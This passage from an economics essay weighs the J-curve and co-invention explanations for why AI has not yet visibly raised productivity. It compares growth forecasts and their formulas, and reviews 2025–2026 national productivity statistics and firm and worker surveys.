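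In the J-curve model, firms give up output today to build assets that, at the margin, are worth what they cost. Bresnahan thinks that many firms have not yet found a use for AI that is worth building. If nobody in the 100-worker firm can think of a better process, it will keep making 100 units while a few workers try out a language model. Measured productivity will be flat because actual productivity has not risen.

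Or the firm may try a redesign that fails. Output falls to 90 for a year and then returns to 100. During that year, the firm's figures are the same as those of a firm whose redesign is about to succeed, so a dip does not guarantee a later gain.

Bresnahan also has a theoretical reason to expect a longer wait. The J-curve model describes a competitive firm that invests as long as it is worthwhile. In his 1995 model with Trajtenberg, firms invent too little, so they may not invent a valuable application even when the technology is ready for it.

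Each view could be right about different firms. The manufacturers that adopted AI early may well have been on a J-curve. But Bresnahan's account better fits the 77% of plants in the 2021 survey that used no AI, because they had no hidden AI investment that could raise productivity later.

National productivity figures can't show how much of the economy belongs in each group. Syverson says that AI could be having an effect even if growth stayed slow while adoption was wide, and that it is too early to know where AI is on its curve. Other data could help, but the tests that follow are inferred from the two arguments, and neither side has proposed them.

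The most useful evidence would be how much firms spend on redesigning work, training staff and preparing data for AI, compared with their spending on AI itself. Heavy spending on these changes in many industries would favor the J-curve. If most firms are buying subscriptions and changing little else, they are making little hidden investment that could produce a later boom.

Since some of that spending will be wasted, researchers would also need to follow the same firms for several years. If the J-curve explains the delay, measured productivity should rise most in the firms that invested the most, once their spending levels off. Bresnahan's view would look stronger if many of those firms abandoned their projects, or if productivity in an industry rose only after someone invented a new application that other firms could adapt.

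## Bullish growth forecasts and the evidence up to late 2026

Economists can put AI into the same formula and get answers that differ tenfold. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the formula they share:

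gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labor's share of value added

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8%.

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, who use a similar formula for the six years to 2030. They define some inputs slightly differently and enter the cost savings as logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which the table converts to percentages.

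| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic: modest | Anthropic: substantial | Anthropic: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Years | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
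| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The second row is the formula's closest term to co-invention, because a firm can't profitably hand a task to AI until somebody has worked out how. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that AI changes. For Acemoglu this is 4.6% in ten years, which is compatible with co-invention as slow as Bresnahan expects. Aghion and Bunel's 30% would require firms in much of the economy to find workable uses within a decade. Anthropic's scenarios cover six years. The share is 4% in the modest scenario, slightly faster than Acemoglu's pace, and 12% in the substantial one. It reaches 30% in the extreme scenario, which also has larger savings on each task.

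Slow co-invention alone would not make the gain small. With Acemoglu's 23% for adoption and Aghion and Bunel's figures for everything else, the gain is still 3.1% (0.60 × 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.57). Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do and how much it saves.

Bresnahan would also object to the formula because it adds up savings on existing tasks, while he expects the largest gains to come from replacing whole production systems. Acemoglu's low figure therefore supports Bresnahan's doubts about the 2020s, but it can't be used to estimate the eventual gain he thinks possible.

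### If AI does the co-invention

Past delays would be a poor guide if AI could do much of the inventing and reorganizing itself. An AI agent can read an insurer's procedures, write new software and test it on last year's claims. At the kind of lagging firm Bresnahan describes, such as the furniture wholesaler with mismatched customer lists, it could match the names and search old emails for unrecorded discounts. AI might also ease the shortage of entrepreneurial knowledge, because a model with some knowledge of every industry may identify a use that neither an AI company nor a hospital would have thought of.

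In *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Stanford economist Chad Jones explained how AI could speed up growth. Jones also worked on the Anthropic scenarios. In his account, living standards depend on the total number of ideas people have ever had, so long-run growth depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas increases. If AI can look for ideas too, population no longer limits growth. He thought AI might automate most coding within a decade. It could then design better algorithms and chips, making it possible to run billions of virtual research assistants, which could design robots for physical work. He considered each step possible but not certain.

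The first steps are already visible in AI research. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, and they think AI tools are already speeding up research generally. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

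This is strong evidence that AI can help to improve AI, but weaker evidence that it can raise productivity at insurers and hospitals, because AI companies are among the easiest places to put AI to use. Their product is software, their data are already digital, and their researchers can often test an idea by running a program.

Growth theory also gives a reason why rapid progress at some tasks may not speed up everything else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe an economy in which every task is hard to do without:

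Y = A × (∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Y is GDP, A is the general level of technology, and Xᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines carry out. A negative ρ means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose ρ is −1, AI takes over half the tasks, and the amount done of the other half stays the same. If AI does ten times as much of its half, GDP rises by 82%. If it does an unlimited amount, GDP only doubles. Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks would raise that limit but not remove it. Aghion and colleagues argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, as long as some essential steps remain hard to improve.

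Co-invention has several steps of this kind. AI can clean a firm's data, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded. A factory can use AI to simulate a new process but still has to run it long enough to find out how often it fails. Somebody has to be responsible for a wrong drug dose. Even with a better model, managers have to agree on who loses authority when the work changes.

Programming offers a test because it is the work that AI has changed most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise in proportion to releases. Bresnahan would predict these gaps if writing code was never the main obstacle. A 30% increase in releases is still large, though, and some of that software may help other firms to use AI.

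New firms might avoid some of these obstacles. An insurer that starts with AI has no old departments to reorganize, and it could take customers from insurers that change too slowly. It would still need regulators' approval, reliable data and customers' trust. So AI will probably shorten the delay, but how much depends on the share of the work that it can't speed up. Jones found the optimistic case persuasive, but he expected profound change over 25 years, not necessarily over five, which is not far from Bresnahan's timing.

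### Productivity in the national statistics

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the gains from AI were starting to show, and estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in output per hour lower, at 2.2% in its March edition and 2.1% in its August edition. These official figures compare the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. Brynjolfsson's number is closer to the growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which the Bureau first put at 2.8%. The Bureau has since cut the equivalent figure for the slightly broader business sector, which includes farming, from 2.8% to 2.5%.

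On either measure, productivity growth in 2025 was good but not extraordinary. Productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, so annual growth slowed in 2025 while AI use was spreading quickly.

US labor productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is also its average growth rate since 1947. The newest release, from November 5, 2026, shows faster growth for the quarter itself. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours by only 0.1%. But quarterly growth is volatile, and it fell from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% and then 0.8% in the next two quarters.

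Brynjolfsson is nevertheless well placed to win a bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist known for his pessimism about growth. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average over the 2020s. It grew by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, so he would win if it grew by about 1% a year from then until the end of 2029.

He could win even if AI has contributed little, because the average includes three years before ChatGPT appeared. In their Federal Reserve staff paper, published in November 2026 but mostly finished in June, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate generative AI. Like Bresnahan, they are not pessimistic about the technology. They think it will probably have large and lasting effects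 on productivity.

In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists point to solid output and weak hiring. This describes how output per hour rose but does not identify the cause. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo thought that productivity might grow even faster if more workers changed jobs and found a better fit for their skills. Low job turnover would also slow AI's contribution to national productivity, because fewer workers would move from firms that are slow to adopt it to those that already use it well.

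Spending on data centers makes the figures harder to interpret. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Imports of chips and other AI goods also surged, which offset part of the boost. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment adds $10 billion to GDP and imports subtract $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion before anyone uses the data center.

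A data center can raise labor productivity once it opens, because its servers produce a lot of output with few workers, but much of that rise would come from capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. The kind of gain Bresnahan describes should appear as higher total factor productivity in many of the industries that use AI.

Manufacturing shows little sign of such breadth. Its labor productivity has grown by only about 0.5% a year since late 2019, and it grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The gap between 0.5% and the 2.2% for business as a whole is wide, although the two rates are not strictly comparable because the Bureau measures factory output differently.

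These statistics can rule out some forecasts but not others. In standard growth models, faster growth in total factor productivity also encourages investment, so if capital's share of income is a third, labor productivity growth eventually rises by one and a half times as much. On that basis, Acemoglu's forecast implies about 0.1 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year, far too little to see in such noisy data. Aghion and Bunel's implies about one point, which slower progress elsewhere could hide. Anthropic's extreme scenario implies about three. No increase that large had appeared by the autumn of 2026, although the scenario runs to 2030 and most of the gain could come late.

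Growth can also stay normal when a new technology succeeds. Jones points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that neither electricity nor computers changed that rate much. He suggests that each big idea may have replaced the fading contribution of the one before. If so, part of AI's contribution might be to keep growth from falling below 2%.

### AI use inside firms

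Data from firms can show more directly whether AI is changing how they work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers, near the end of 2025. They calculated the gain in revenue per worker by subtracting the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue that each executive credited to AI. The average gain was 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026.

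When the researchers asked directly about output per worker, executives gave higher figures. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind real improvements, in line with the J-curve. They note that the gains executives reported directly for 2025 were close to the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026. But the executives may have been too optimistic, and the national figures offer some support for this. If AI's contribution had risen from 0.6% to 1.8%, productivity growth should have been more than a percentage point faster in 2026, unless something else slowed it. It was 2.1% both in 2025 and in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

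Firms' planned AI spending looks too small for deep reorganization. Among firms with at least 500 workers, median expected spending for 2026 was $300,000 in total and $258 per employee. Among smaller firms, the figures were $12,500 and $357. Subscriptions, services and training made up more than half of spending at large firms and about two-thirds at small ones. Capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the expected productivity gain, whereas in the 1990s it contributed about as much as total factor productivity. Most firms now rent AI from the companies that own the data centers.

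Renting makes AI easier to adopt, as Bresnahan hoped. But these firms' AI spending goes mostly on subscriptions, which is evidence against the J-curve as the explanation for their results. The survey may understate their hidden investment, because executives might not count the time staff spend redesigning their work as spending on AI.

The gains that did appear came from the sources Bresnahan emphasizes. Firms that invested in AI mainly to improve products or reach customers had gains about one percentage point larger than other firms in the same broad sector. Firms that wanted to cut labor costs did no better than the rest, and half of all firms expected AI to replace no roles. Revenue is an imperfect measure of national gain, since a company that wins customers with better marketing may simply take them from a rival. But executives reported gains in every broad sector, including construction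 and low-skill services, a wider spread than Bresnahan's description of 2024 would suggest.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found that use among workers was wide but shallow. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each person ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but use passed 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task.

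So AI use is no longer "extremely narrow", though large gains from it may still be. Bick and colleagues also found that people who do very similar work differ widely in whether they use AI, so the technology's capabilities explain only part of the pattern. Scores that predict which tasks are exposed to AI accounted for between 7% and 44% of the variation in use across tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that begin with exposed tasks. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, data privacy and weaker technical skills may hold them back, while workers with more autonomy find it easier to experiment.

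The survey also gives a reason to expect workers to use AI for more of their work. Experienced users apply it to more tasks, and people whose main tasks suit it are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Workers may have to learn the basics only once and can then extend them with little effort. This learning can spread without a management decision, so it could move faster than the mainframe replacements Bresnahan studied, though it mostly improves existing jobs.
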